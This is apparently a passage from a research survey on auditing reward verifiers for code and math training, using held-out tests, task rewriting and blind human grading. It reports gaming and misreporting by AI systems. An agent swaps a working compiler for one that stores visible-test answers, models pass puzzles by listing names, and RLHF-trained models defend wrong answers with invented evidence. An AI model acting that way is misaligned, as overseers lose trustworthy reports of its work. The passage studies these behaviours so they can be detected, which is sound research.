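If the verifier checks a patch to existing software with only the tests related to the bug, an auditor can run the rest of the repository's test suite. Those tests mainly show whether the patch has broken something else, so the auditor may also have to write new ones for the bug itself. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 19.71% of the agent-written patches that had passed the original suite.

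### Searching for inputs that break a program

The official contest tests that He and colleagues treated as the truth also accept some wrong programs. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, asked five coding agents to find such cases on AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. For each of 106 problems, an agent built a test suite from the problem statement and one accepted solution. It never saw the official tests or the programs under audit, so it could not tailor its tests to them. The audit covered 20,375 accepted programs by human contestants.

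The first results contained many false alarms. The tests written by Codex flagged an accepted program if its output differed from the one on which eight accepted solutions agreed. They flagged 736 programs, seven of which the researchers removed because the failures were not reproducible. The researchers then checked the expected outputs against a larger sample of accepted programs. In 125 cases, most of the sample matched the flagged program instead, and 123 of these cases were on a single problem. One bad set of expected outputs had therefore produced about a sixth of the remaining flags. The researchers removed another 15 programs whose outputs differed only by rounding.

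This left 589 wrongly accepted programs, or 2.9% of those audited. The five agents together found 906, or 4.4%. Human reviewers checked a sample of 203 findings and overturned none.

Illegal inputs caused even more false alarms. A program that sorts tasks by their dependencies may fail if two tasks depend on each other, but that is not a bug if the problem rules out such cases. A model that had not seen the failing inputs wrote a checking program from the problem statement, and this program rejected illegal inputs. Across the five agents, the researchers dropped 1,094 programs that failed only on illegal inputs, more than the 906 they confirmed.

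Xie and colleagues also ran the agents' tests on programs that AtCoder had rejected. Excluding programs that were only too slow, the agents' suites caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, compared with 93.6% for the official tests when the researchers reran them. The same number of random inputs did 10.9 points worse than the official tests. Codex's suite missed 1,136 programs that the official one caught, so an auditor would do best to run both.

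People wrote all the audited programs, without the pressure to exploit the tests that training puts on a policy, so these rates do not show how often AtCoder's tests would accept a wrong program from a trained policy.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests verifiers directly for defects before training begins. Such defects include running only the visible tests or accepting printed output as proof that a program works.

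### Combining features and rewriting tasks

The features of a large program can each work alone but fail when used together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses visible tests that each exercise one feature and held-out tests that each combine several, as a user would. In the database task, separate visible tests cover joining tables and grouping rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The written specification requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both suites. The 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

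Coding agents repeatedly revised their programs to pass the visible tests. This search involves no training, but it puts similar pressure on the tests. Visible scores came close to 100% in most settings. With Claude Code, held-out scores were 43 to 48 points lower than visible scores under each of three search procedures. The gap was smaller for stronger models but was never zero.

According to the abstract, the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the detailed analysis, the figure is about 27 and applies to the 90th percentile of runs, so it describes the worst results rather than typical ones. Code size also predicts the gap only loosely, with an R² of 0.21, where 1 is a perfect fit.

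In one run, an agent building a C compiler first wrote a genuine one, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure later replaced it with a program that stored the answers to the visible tests. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Such exploits were rare. More often, a program's features worked separately but did not share the information they needed. One such database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

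Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, although they describe the database failure as unintentional. Another of their experiments suggests that some of the gap reflects the difficulty of the tasks. They added tests of combined features to the visible suite, which should have closed the gap if the agents had lacked only the right feedback. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on the compiler and barely changed on several others. The researchers conclude that some combinations are hard to implement even when an agent can test them.

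An auditor can avoid this problem by changing the task without changing its difficulty. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did this for puzzles in which a model must find a general rule. A puzzle describes several trains, states which ones go east, and asks for a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checks only whether the answer classifies the listed trains correctly, so it also accepts an answer that just names the eastbound trains.

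The audit renames every train and car, keeps their properties, and checks the same answer again. A general rule still passes, but an answer that lists the old names fails. The audit needs no second answer from the model and no new solution to the puzzle, and the renamed puzzle is as hard as the original.

Models trained with RLVR, including the GPT-5 family, gave some answers that passed the original check but failed the renamed one, while models trained without RLVR gave none. Of these shortcut answers, 458 occurred in the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 in the easier half. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some of the shortcut answers were plain lists, and others were lists disguised as rules.

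The model families differ in many ways besides RLVR, so this comparison cannot establish the cause. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model, changing only the verifier. A gap between the two checks appeared midway through training and kept growing when the original check was the reward, but stayed near zero when the renamed check was used instead.

Renaming misses a wrong rule that happens to fit the listed trains, because the rule will fit them equally well under new names. The method also requires changes that are known to preserve the right answer, which are easier to find for logic puzzles than for most software.

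### Checking against a reference, and against the rules

An audit can also find more errors because it applies stricter rules than the verifier. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared its own audit with six existing verifiers on 716 GPU kernels, small programs that carry out heavy calculations on graphics processors. Most of the kernels came from language models, but some were handwritten and some were built to break the rules.

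Verifiers for such kernels usually compare the output with a reference program's and allow a fixed margin for rounding error. Li and colleagues instead ran the reference at both normal and higher precision and used the difference to set a margin for each input. They also varied the size and layout of the data and called each kernel several times. One kernel returned the correct output on the first call and wrong outputs on the next two.

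A second part of the audit looked for kernels that left the computation to an existing library. It replaced the library's results with random numbers and checked whether each kernel's output changed. A third part checked for kernels that interfered with the measurement of their speed, and found none.

Depending on the verifier, between 51.7% and 66.9% of the accepted kernels failed the audit, excluding those the audit could not decide. Few of these failures involved wrong results. In the two main collections of generated kernels, the audit found wrong output in 4.0 to 10.1% of the accepted kernels and forbidden library use in 51.9 to 67.5%. The study added the ban on library use itself, and the prompts used to generate those collections contained no general ban. Much of the disagreement between the verifiers and the audit therefore comes from the audit's stricter reading of the task.

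Human reviewers were more lenient than the audit. They did not know its verdicts, and they allowed a kernel to use a library if this was openly declared. The audit passed only an estimated 62.6% of the kernels they considered clean, but failed 96.4% of those they considered defective. In one disputed case, a handwritten kernel used a library for 99.6% of its running time, but its description said that it left those calculations unchanged.

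The audit was inconclusive for 147 kernels (20.5%), for example because a kernel would not run or the reference was too imprecise. The error rate excludes these kernels, although reviewers found defects in 8 of the 19 they sampled.

### Faults in generated tests

Language models now write many held-out tests, and these tests need checking too. The survey's figure given earlier, for repair tasks whose tests accept a known-incorrect patch, comes from Rajan's study. On SWE-bench Verified, a model found such a patch for 9 of 49 tasks at the first attempt, and two more rounds with the earlier failures as feedback raised the total to 14. On R2E-Gym, a collection of repair tasks used for training, a single attempt per task succeeded on 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result.

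To see whether ordinary submissions benefit from weak tests, Rajan compared the pass rates of 134 submissions from various models on the 14 weakly tested tasks and the other 35. After adjusting for human developers' difficulty ratings, the rates were 14.14 points higher on the weakly tested tasks, with a 95% interval of 11.80 to 16.48. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the submissions as separate studies although they all attempted the same 49 tasks. All the weakly tested tasks also come from two software projects. If those tasks are easier than their ratings suggest, nearly every model would show the same difference even without submitting any wrong patches.

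Rajan then tried to repair 11 tasks by having a language model write tests that would reject the wrong patches. A model judge read the new tests and judged 10 of the 11 tasks repaired. When Rajan ran eight of the approved tests, only one worked as intended. Six failed on the reference solution, so they would reject a correct patch, and one could not run. Some of the faulty tests loaded code incorrectly, and others checked that a function did the opposite of what its documentation described.

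Rajan therefore added a gate that runs every new test on the reference solution before it goes to the judge. If the test fails, the gate discards it and the model writes another. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed, the 61.9% that the survey reports. With these further attempts, 9 of the 11 tasks were repaired, compared with only 3 if the failed tests had been discarded and not replaced. Asking for more tests worked as well as asking for different kinds of test. The gated run cost $3.60 in model fees, compared with $5.57 for the run without a gate.

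Passing the gate shows only that a test accepts one correct solution. The test may still reject other correct solutions, for example by requiring the exact wording of an error message. If the reference solution is wrong, the gate will approve tests that enforce its mistake. Comparing several independent solutions, as Xie and colleagues did, reduces both risks. Contest problems have thousands of accepted solutions, but a bug in a repository often has only the fix that its maintainers adopted.

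## Human grading as an audit

Human graders can judge an output against the task itself instead of a reference solution, and can check things that tests rarely cover, such as whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. But they also overlook errors, interpret the same task differently, and can be swayed by what they know about an output, so a sound grading procedure guards against all three problems.

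### A grading procedure

The auditor starts by drawing outputs at random from those the verifier accepted during training. If the auditor instead picks outputs that look suspicious, their error rate can't be used to estimate the error rate among the rest. Outputs from a later benchmark run are a weaker substitute, because the policy has had more chance to learn what the verifier misses on the training problems than on the benchmark problems.

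Graders should not see the verifier's verdict. A grader who knows that a program passed its tests may look less carefully for bugs, and the audit then repeats the verifier's errors. If every output in the batch passed, graders can guess the verdict even when it is left off the form. Mixing in some rejected outputs removes this clue and also shows how often the verifier rejects correct work.

Written rules keep graders from applying different standards. In the earlier median example, one grader might pass the program that returns the lower middle value and another might fail it, although both understand what it does. The auditor should write rules that settle such cases before grading starts. The rules should also specify whether a harmless slip in the working counts as a failure, and separate wrong results from poor style. Trying the rules on a few outputs, which the auditor then leaves out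 of the count, will reveal gaps in them.

Two people then grade each output independently. When one of them misses something, their grades often disagree. With a single grader, the mistake would go into the result and nothing in the data would reveal it.

The auditor measures how often the two agree, but the raw percentage can mislead when most outputs are correct. Suppose two graders each reject 10 of 200 outputs and agree on 96% of the batch. They disagree on eight outputs, so they rejected only six of the same ones. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this by discounting the agreement that chance would produce:

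κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each grader accepts 95% of the outputs, so they would agree by chance on 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 of them. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A low value is often a sign of unclear rules.

When the two graders disagree, a third person adjudicates by reading both graders' reasons and deciding under the written rules, also without knowing the verifier's verdict. Without this step, the more senior or more stubborn grader may get their way. The auditor should keep the original grades, because the agreement figure must be calculated from them. Adjudicating some outputs on which the graders agreed also helps, since two people can make the same mistake.

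Finally, graders need the option to answer "cannot tell". Without it they have to guess, and the auditor counts their guesses as findings. If graders find 10 of 100 accepted outputs wrong and cannot decide on another 8, the auditor can report that between 10% and 18% of the sample is wrong.

### Mathematical counterexamples

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to disprove false mathematical statements, each made by removing one condition from a true theorem. One theorem gives a formula for the minimal polynomial of √a + √b, the simplest polynomial that has this number as a root, provided that a, b and ab are all non-squares. Without the condition on a, the model can give the counterexample a = 1 and b = 2. The formula then gives x⁴ − 6x² + 1, but 1 + √2 is already a root of the simpler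 x² − 2x − 1. For each statement, a language model wrote a short program that checks whether the remaining conditions hold and the conclusion fails.

The researchers first considered auditing the source code of these programs. They gave up because the programs use shortcuts that are incomplete in theory but work on the cases that arise, which made judging the code slow and subjective. Instead, one of the researchers, with graduate-level training in the relevant fields, judged 177 of the models' answers. The verifier had accepted 101 of them, and 99 of those were valid, so the false-accept share was 2.0%. Of the 76 rejected answers, 74 were invalid.

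One of the two wrongly accepted answers met the remaining conditions but did not contradict the conclusion. The other described a mathematical field incorrectly. Zouak and colleagues trace no error to a faulty verifier program, which is hard to reconcile with the first answer because the program was supposed to check the conclusion. In one of the two wrong rejections, the model had followed a misleading description of the required format. In the other, the statement was still true after the researchers removed the condition, and the model had correctly answered that no counterexample exists.

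The audit has a single grader, so it cannot measure agreement between graders, and that grader is also an author with an interest in the verifier's success. Zouak and colleagues describe the judgements as independent of the verifier but do not say whether the grader could see its verdicts. The answers came from test problems, although models trained against the verifier wrote 146 of the 177. The low error rate is therefore useful evidence about what such models produce after training, but it does not show how many wrong answers the verifier rewarded during training.

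### Outputs of scientific software

In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) had two annotators grade every item. In each task, a coding agent sees what a piece of scientific software returns for certain inputs and has to write a program that behaves the same way. The verifier compares the two programs' outputs on hidden inputs, allowing for rounding and equivalent file formats. The researchers use it to select examples for a model to imitate, not to set a reward in reinforcement learning.

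After fixing the verifier's settings, they chose 100 new tasks and prepared one valid and one invalid output bundle for each. The invalid bundles contained deliberate errors, such as a wrong unit or results spliced in from another input. The annotators graded these 200 bundles blind and agreed on 192 (96.0%). Because half the bundles were valid, chance agreement was about 50%, so kappa was about 0.92. In the unbalanced example above, the same raw agreement gave a kappa of only 0.58.

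Adjudication overturned four of the researchers' labels. Measured against the corrected labels, the verifier accepted 2 of the 100 invalid bundles and rejected 2 of the 100 valid ones. The remaining errors concerned numerical tolerances and whether two surfaces had the same shape.

The 2.0% is a false-positive rate on a set in which the researchers made half the programs correct. For a policy that is seldom right, the share of accepted programs that are wrong could be much higher. Seven of the eight models that tried a sample of these tasks solved between 2% and 6% of them. If 50 of 1,000 programs were right and the verifier still misjudged 2% of both right and wrong programs, it would accept 49 right programs and 19 wrong ones, so 28% of the accepted programs would be wrong. The real figure could be lower because a program has to match on every hidden input, or higher if the agents' own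 mistakes are subtler than the planted ones.

### Right answers with unsound reasoning

When a verifier compares only final answers, someone has to read the working to know whether it is sound. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes such an audit of a four-billion-parameter model that was rewarded in training only for correct final answers. The model wrote four solutions to each of 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics graded the solutions, setting aside problems beyond their expertise.

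The researchers call a sudden jump from invalid working to the right answer a "miracle step". In one example, a solution sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line gives the correct answer, x = 73. Other flawed solutions reach the right answer by coincidence, for example by cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. The researchers suspect that the model remembers some answers. When they made it answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the miracle-step cases, compared with 63% of the other flawed solutions.

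The annotators judged 152 of 403 solutions with the right answer, or 38%, to be unsound. This figure depends heavily on the grading rules. If the task is only to find the answer, none of the 152 is a wrong acceptance. The study's breakdown of 131 flawed solutions includes 15 in which the error made no difference, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|. In another 34, the model skipped a check, such as whether a divisor was zero, but the result happened to be right.

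The researchers also compared the human grades with those of a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 859 solutions. About half of the solutions came from the model described above, and the rest came from a model trained with a reward for sound reasoning.

| | Judge: sound | Judge: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators: sound | 462 | 93 |
| Annotators: unsound | 9 | 295 |

The judge missed only 9 of the 304 solutions that the annotators found unsound. However, it also flagged 93 that they considered sound, which is 24% of the 388 it flagged. The study concludes that the judge wrongly flags very few solutions, citing a precision of 98.1%, but that is the precision for the label "sound". The precision for "unsound" is 76%. An auditor who relied on the judge alone would report that 45% of the solutions were unsound, compared with the annotators' 35%.

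Human grading also showed that rewarding sound reasoning produced more sound solutions but left the number of unsound ones almost unchanged. Annotators found 153 unsound solutions among the 457 right answers from the model trained this way. The remaining flaws may be milder, since the judge found 71% fewer miracle steps.

The study reports no measure of agreement among the four annotators. They also graded four leading models of 2025 on 32 problems that the small model had never solved by sound reasoning. Unsound reasoning led to 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. But o4-mini often wrote so little that the annotators struggled to judge its reasoning, which shows why they needed a "cannot tell" option. The researchers acknowledge that this difficulty may have raised o4-mini's count.

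### Patches that pass tests but would not be merged

Software maintainers expect more of a patch than passing tests. For *Research Update* (2025), staff at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed 15 patches that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for two large open-source projects. Four passed the human developers' tests, which the agent had not seen, but none was ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation, but only one got the core function wrong. The staff estimated the four would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on an average task.

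METR excluded several other runs in which the agent had found the developers' own fix online. A copied fix can pass both the tests and a code review, so an auditor may need to read the record of what the agent did.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger study with four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and decided whether they would merge each one. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

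METR treats that 68% as the best score a patch writer could expect and divides each model's merge rate by it, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

The division is exact only if maintainers reject good model patches as often as good human patches and never accept a bad one. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, a raw rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the patches were good, not 50%. The human patches are also an imperfect baseline, because the maintainers judged old code without their usual automatic checks and may have recognized some of the patches.

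Maintainers would reject half of the patches, but the rejected patches were not necessarily wrong. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. An auditor counting wrong acceptances would leave out the patches that failed only on quality, unless the task had asked for code that met the project's standards. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after a review, as human developers usually do, and METR does not claim that they would be unable to do so. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

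To make up for the missing checks, METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automatic grader. This may have led them to overlook some functional faults. Only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so the study has no direct measure of agreement between maintainers. The repeated review of merged patches is a partial substitute, and it suggests that experts often disagree on whether to merge a patch.

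### Reviews of the tests themselves

Human reviewers can also examine the tests instead of the outputs. OpenAI published two such reviews in 2026, and many of the faults it found were tests that reject correct programs.

The first, in February, covered 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The rate may be much lower among the other 362 problems, since over-strict tests are one reason models fail.

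METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch among the failures on only one problem. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's result, because METR asked whether a particular rejected patch was good, while OpenAI asked whether the tests would reject some good patch. A test can be too strict even when the patch it rejects is wrong. METR's sample was also small and did not concentrate on the problems that are hardest for models.

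OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second review, which covered the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a collection of longer tasks that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. For each flagged task, investigator agents explored the code, ran tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed every flagged task, forming their own view from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis.

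The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. From these results OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation. Some tests reject correct programs because they require implementation details that the prompt never mentions, and others because they enforce requirements that no reader could infer. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were less common. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, which leaves roughly 180 broken tasks with a different main fault.

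The agents were less likely to notice the weak tests, and their review gave 4.1% for the same category. An auditor looking for wrong acceptances should therefore be wary of relying on agents alone. The filter may also have missed many weak tests, because it looked at failed attempts, and weak tests let wrong attempts pass. Nobody in either group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

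OpenAI's figures imply that models pass many broken tasks. The best pass rate it quotes is 80.3%, or 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are unbroken, so at least 105 of the passes must be on broken tasks. In some of these, a weak test may have accepted an incomplete fix. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it from its training data.

### Answers that mislead graders

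Training can make outputs harder for people to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward represents human approval instead of the result of an automatic check. The two tasks were answering questions about a long passage and writing programs, and people had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each output was correct.

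After training, the models convinced graders more often, but their answers were not correct more often. The graders' false-positive rate rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task. Although nobody had trained the models to deceive, they defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests graders tried.

These experiments used small models that are now several generations old, and graders who worked quickly. In an audit of a verifier, by contrast, the policy gets no reward for pleasing the graders, so a policy trained only on unit tests has no direct incentive to write bugs that people overlook. This protection weakens if the developer feeds the audit's grades back into the reward, because the policy can then learn what the graders miss.

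Liu and colleagues later found a similar effect with model judges: in their 2026 study, a policy trained to satisfy one judge also scored well with another that was not used in training. No comparable experiment has yet established whether training against unit tests or answer keys makes wrong outputs more convincing to people. The miracle steps show that such training can leave a model reaching right answers through bad reasoning, but the annotators in that study spotted the gaps.

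### When graders are reliable

Grading works best when the output is easy to check. A grader with the right background can verify a counterexample by calculation, but a long program may have a fault that appears only on an input nobody thinks to try. Graders also disagree more on difficult cases. Annotators agreed on 14 of 16 bundles from the eight tasks that Li, Shi and colleagues had marked in advance as high-risk, compared with 178 of 184 from the other tasks.

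Graders need both expertise and time. The mathematics annotators skipped problems beyond their abilities, which avoids uninformed grades but leaves the hardest problems out of the audit. METR's maintainers knew their projects well and still rejected nearly a third of the patches their projects had accepted. Graders under time pressure tend to rely on how an output looks, which approval-based training improves.

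An auditor can test graders by including outputs already known to be good or bad. METR's merged patches served as known good outputs, and the altered outputs in the scientific tasks served as known bad ones. If graders catch 16 of 20 planted bugs, and those bugs are as hard to find as real ones, the graders probably miss about a fifth of the real bugs too.

Language models can help graders by running tests, searching a large codebase or suggesting an input that might break a program. A grader can check such a suggestion by running it, so a wrong one only wastes time. A model's opinion that a solution is sound is riskier, because the grader may accept it without checking the solution. It is safer for graders to record their own judgement before they see the model's, as OpenAI's engineers did. Keeping both judgements shows how often the model changed a grader's mind and in which direction.

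The human grading in the mathematics study was not independent of the model judge. Annotators could consult language models while grading, and they sorted errors into categories that Gemini had drafted, so some of their agreement with the Gemini judge may come from this shared source. In a separate check, people reviewed 1,320 scores that Gemini had given to solutions and called 1,301 of them (98.6%) accurate. When annotators gave their own verdicts on whether solutions were sound, they agreed with Gemini only 88.1% of the time. The two tasks differ, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if people are slow to reject a score they have already seen.

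## A study that joined held-out tests to human adjudication

Zhang's July 2026 experiment combined both kinds of audit. Zhang used held-out tests to flag rewarded programs that might be wrong, and a person then determined which were. Zhang also trained a second set of models on stricter tests and so could measure how rewarding wrong programs affected the policy, a question Rajan's audit of weak test suites had not answered.

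### Two arms with different tests

Zhang trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, in two sets of runs, or arms. In the first arm, a program earned a reward if it passed the original MBPP tests, about three per task. In the second, it had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Both arms used the same 250 tasks, five random seeds and amount of computation, so any systematic difference between them should come from the tests. Each run lasted 400 steps of GRPO, with eight programs per group and no KL penalty.

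Zhang then compared the arms on 292 tasks that neither had trained on: 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with extra tests. The score was the share of programs that passed the extra tests. Those tests come from the same source as the second arm's reward, so any quirks the two share would favour that arm.

For the MBPP+ suite in this study, Zhang ran only the extra tests, which on most tasks include none of the original ones. As a result, 1.4% of the programs rewarded in the second arm, across all the models in the study, failed an original test.

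### A plan fixed in advance

Zhang preregistered the experiment, which means recording the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, explain that this separates confirmatory research, which tests a stated hypothesis, from exploratory research, which looks for patterns that later studies can test. Without a plan, a researcher can choose the analysis after seeing which one gives the most striking result. Researchers may still depart from the plan if they report the change and explain it. Preregistration does not prevent fraud, and gaps in a plan can still leave researchers some choice later.

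Zhang labels the comparison of the two arms on new tasks as confirmatory, along with the test of whether an audit before training predicts where wrong programs will earn rewards. The share of those programs that a person confirmed as wrong is labeled exploratory, and so is the explanation of why that share did not grow.

The plan went through three versions because its first checks failed. Before starting the main runs, Zhang examined 24 programs that passed MBPP and failed MBPP+ to check that the scoring worked. It did, but eight of the verdicts depended on peculiarities of the tests rather than on the programs. A second check, of 20 programs already labelled wrong, overturned six of the labels. Zhang later calculated from the plan's figures that this second check had only about a 1% chance of succeeding.

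The second version of the plan therefore replaced sampling with a review of every such program. It also set the wording of three possible conclusions, each tied to a range for the share of programs confirmed as wrong. The third version added two more models before Zhang had any data from them.

### The audit before training

Before training the model, Zhang had it write 16 programs for each task and ran both sets of tests on them. Among the programs that pass a task's MBPP tests, the share that fail the extra tests is the task's leakiness. If 12 of the 16 programs pass MBPP and 3 of those fail MBPP+, the leakiness is 3/12, or 25%. Measuring leakiness for the 250 training tasks requires generating 4,000 programs but no training.

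Zhang then ranked the tasks twice, once by leakiness and once by the share of each task's programs rewarded in training that failed the extra tests. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.80, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was still 0.79 when adjusted for task difficulty. On the 77 tasks with some measured leakiness, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

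A task that scores zero may still leak. If only four of its 16 programs pass MBPP and all four also pass MBPP+, its true leakiness could still be as high as 60%. Programs written during training later exposed leaks in 74 tasks that the first audit had scored as clean, although these added little to the total.

The correlation also doesn't show that the audit predicts real bugs, because both rankings come from the same extra tests. If one of those tests wrongly rejects correct programs, it will do so both before and during training, and the task will rank high both times.

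### Judging the programs that failed

Faults of this kind come from how the extra tests are made. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, the tool that produced MBPP+. EvalPlus prompts ChatGPT for unusual inputs, alters them automatically to make many more, and compares each program's output with that of the dataset's reference solution. If the reference solution has a bug, a program must reproduce its wrong outputs to pass the tests.

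In the first arm, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the extra tests. Zhang either classified each program as verified wrong or attributed its failure to one of four causes that were not the model's fault.

| Cause of the failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The tests reject correct code | A task asks for the longest run of capital letters. The reference solution has a bug, so the tests expect 0 for "Aaa" instead of 1. |
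| The input breaks the task's rules | A task specifies a whole number, but three tests supply decimals such as 1000000.0. |
| The reference follows an unstated convention | A task says to drop names that start with a small letter. The reference also drops names with a capital after the first letter. |
| The program runs out of time or memory | A correct but slow program exceeds the limit on a large input. |

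Written rules for individual tasks specify which failures to excuse, and a script applies them to every program. A program that also fails a valid test still counts as wrong. One task asks whether the brackets in an expression balance, and its tests include an empty expression, which the instructions do not cover. Of the 81 programs that failed this task, 60 failed only that test and were excused, while the other 21 had further faults.

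Models can misread a task in the same way, so programs from both arms can fail every test even when the tests are correct. Zhang therefore decided against assuming the tests were faulty whenever this happened.

Over several rounds of revision to the rules, the share of verified wrong programs fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and finally to 47.57%, or 1,342 of the 2,821. Each new rule could only remove programs from the wrong count, so the revisions could not inflate the result, but an overly generous rule would understate it.

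The 95% interval around the final figure is 36.4% to 60.5%, which is wide for 2,821 judgements. Treating the judgements as independent would give roughly 46% to 49%, but the programs cluster by task, and a single ruling can decide dozens of them. One ruling, for example, excused all 97 failures on the task with decimal inputs. Zhang therefore calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random and recomputing the share.

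The clustering also affects how to read the 47.57%. When every task counts equally, the average share of verified wrong programs is 80.8%. On most tasks with failures, the programs were mostly wrong, while a few tasks with faulty tests contributed many correct ones. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the failures, though some of these repairs would be to MBPP+ rather than MBPP.

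The audit's human grading has weaknesses. Zhang, the study's author, made every ruling alone, so agreement between graders could not be measured. The rulings also could not be blind to the verifier's verdict, because every program in the pool had passed one suite and failed the other. Language models ran the analysis and helped design the study, and models from a second family cross-checked parts of it, but Zhang made the final decisions. The study's data release includes the written rules and the reasons for each, so others can at least dispute them.

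### Counting failed tests as errors

Without the adjudication, an auditor would have reported 2,821 wrong programs instead of 1,342, 2.1 times as many. Zhang's own version of this naive count is 2,694, almost exactly double 1,342.

The same correction applies to the share of rewarded programs that were wrong. Zhang gives 8.82% as the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, but the study's other figures fit only if this is a share of all programs. In the first arm, 49.97% of all programs passed both sets of tests. Adding the 8.82% that passed only the MBPP tests gives an average reward of 58.79%. This is 8.37 points above the second arm's 50.42%, which matches the difference Zhang reports. On this reading, the first arm rewarded about 18,800 of its roughly 32,000 programs. Counting every rewarded program that failed the extra tests as wrong would give a false-accept share of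 15.0%, which adjudication reduces to 7.1%.

Zhang judged only the programs that the extra tests rejected. The adjudication therefore corrects those tests' false alarms, but even the lower figure leaves out any wrong program that passed both suites.

Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

| | Qwen | DeepSeek-Coder | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
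| Correlation between leakiness and later failures | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Difference in failures between leaky and other tasks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Rewarded programs that failed the extra tests | 2,821 | 2,151 | 2,176 |
| Verified wrong | 1,342 (47.57%) | 976 (45.37%) | 1,366 (62.78%) |

The higher share for Llama may reflect a less thorough review. Zhang examined Llama's failures least, and in 9.3% of them the code extracted from the model's answer was not valid Python. Zhang also reports much narrower intervals for the two added models, about ±2 points for DeepSeek-Coder and ±1 point for Llama. These intervals reflect only the variation between runs on the same tasks, so they do not show that the two shares are more certain than Qwen's.

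### Model judges and the same programs

Zhang also tested whether model judges could identify the wrong programs, but did not use their ratings to decide which programs were wrong. Two much larger models, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read programs by the two added models without running them or seeing the verdicts. Zhang measured how well they separated verified wrong programs from correct ones by AUC, the probability that a judge rates a random wrong program as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance. GPT-5.6 scored about 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.89, while ranking by length alone gave about 0.65. GPT-5.6's score may be too high because it had earlier reviewed the study's code, although Zhang removed the six tasks it was known to have seen.

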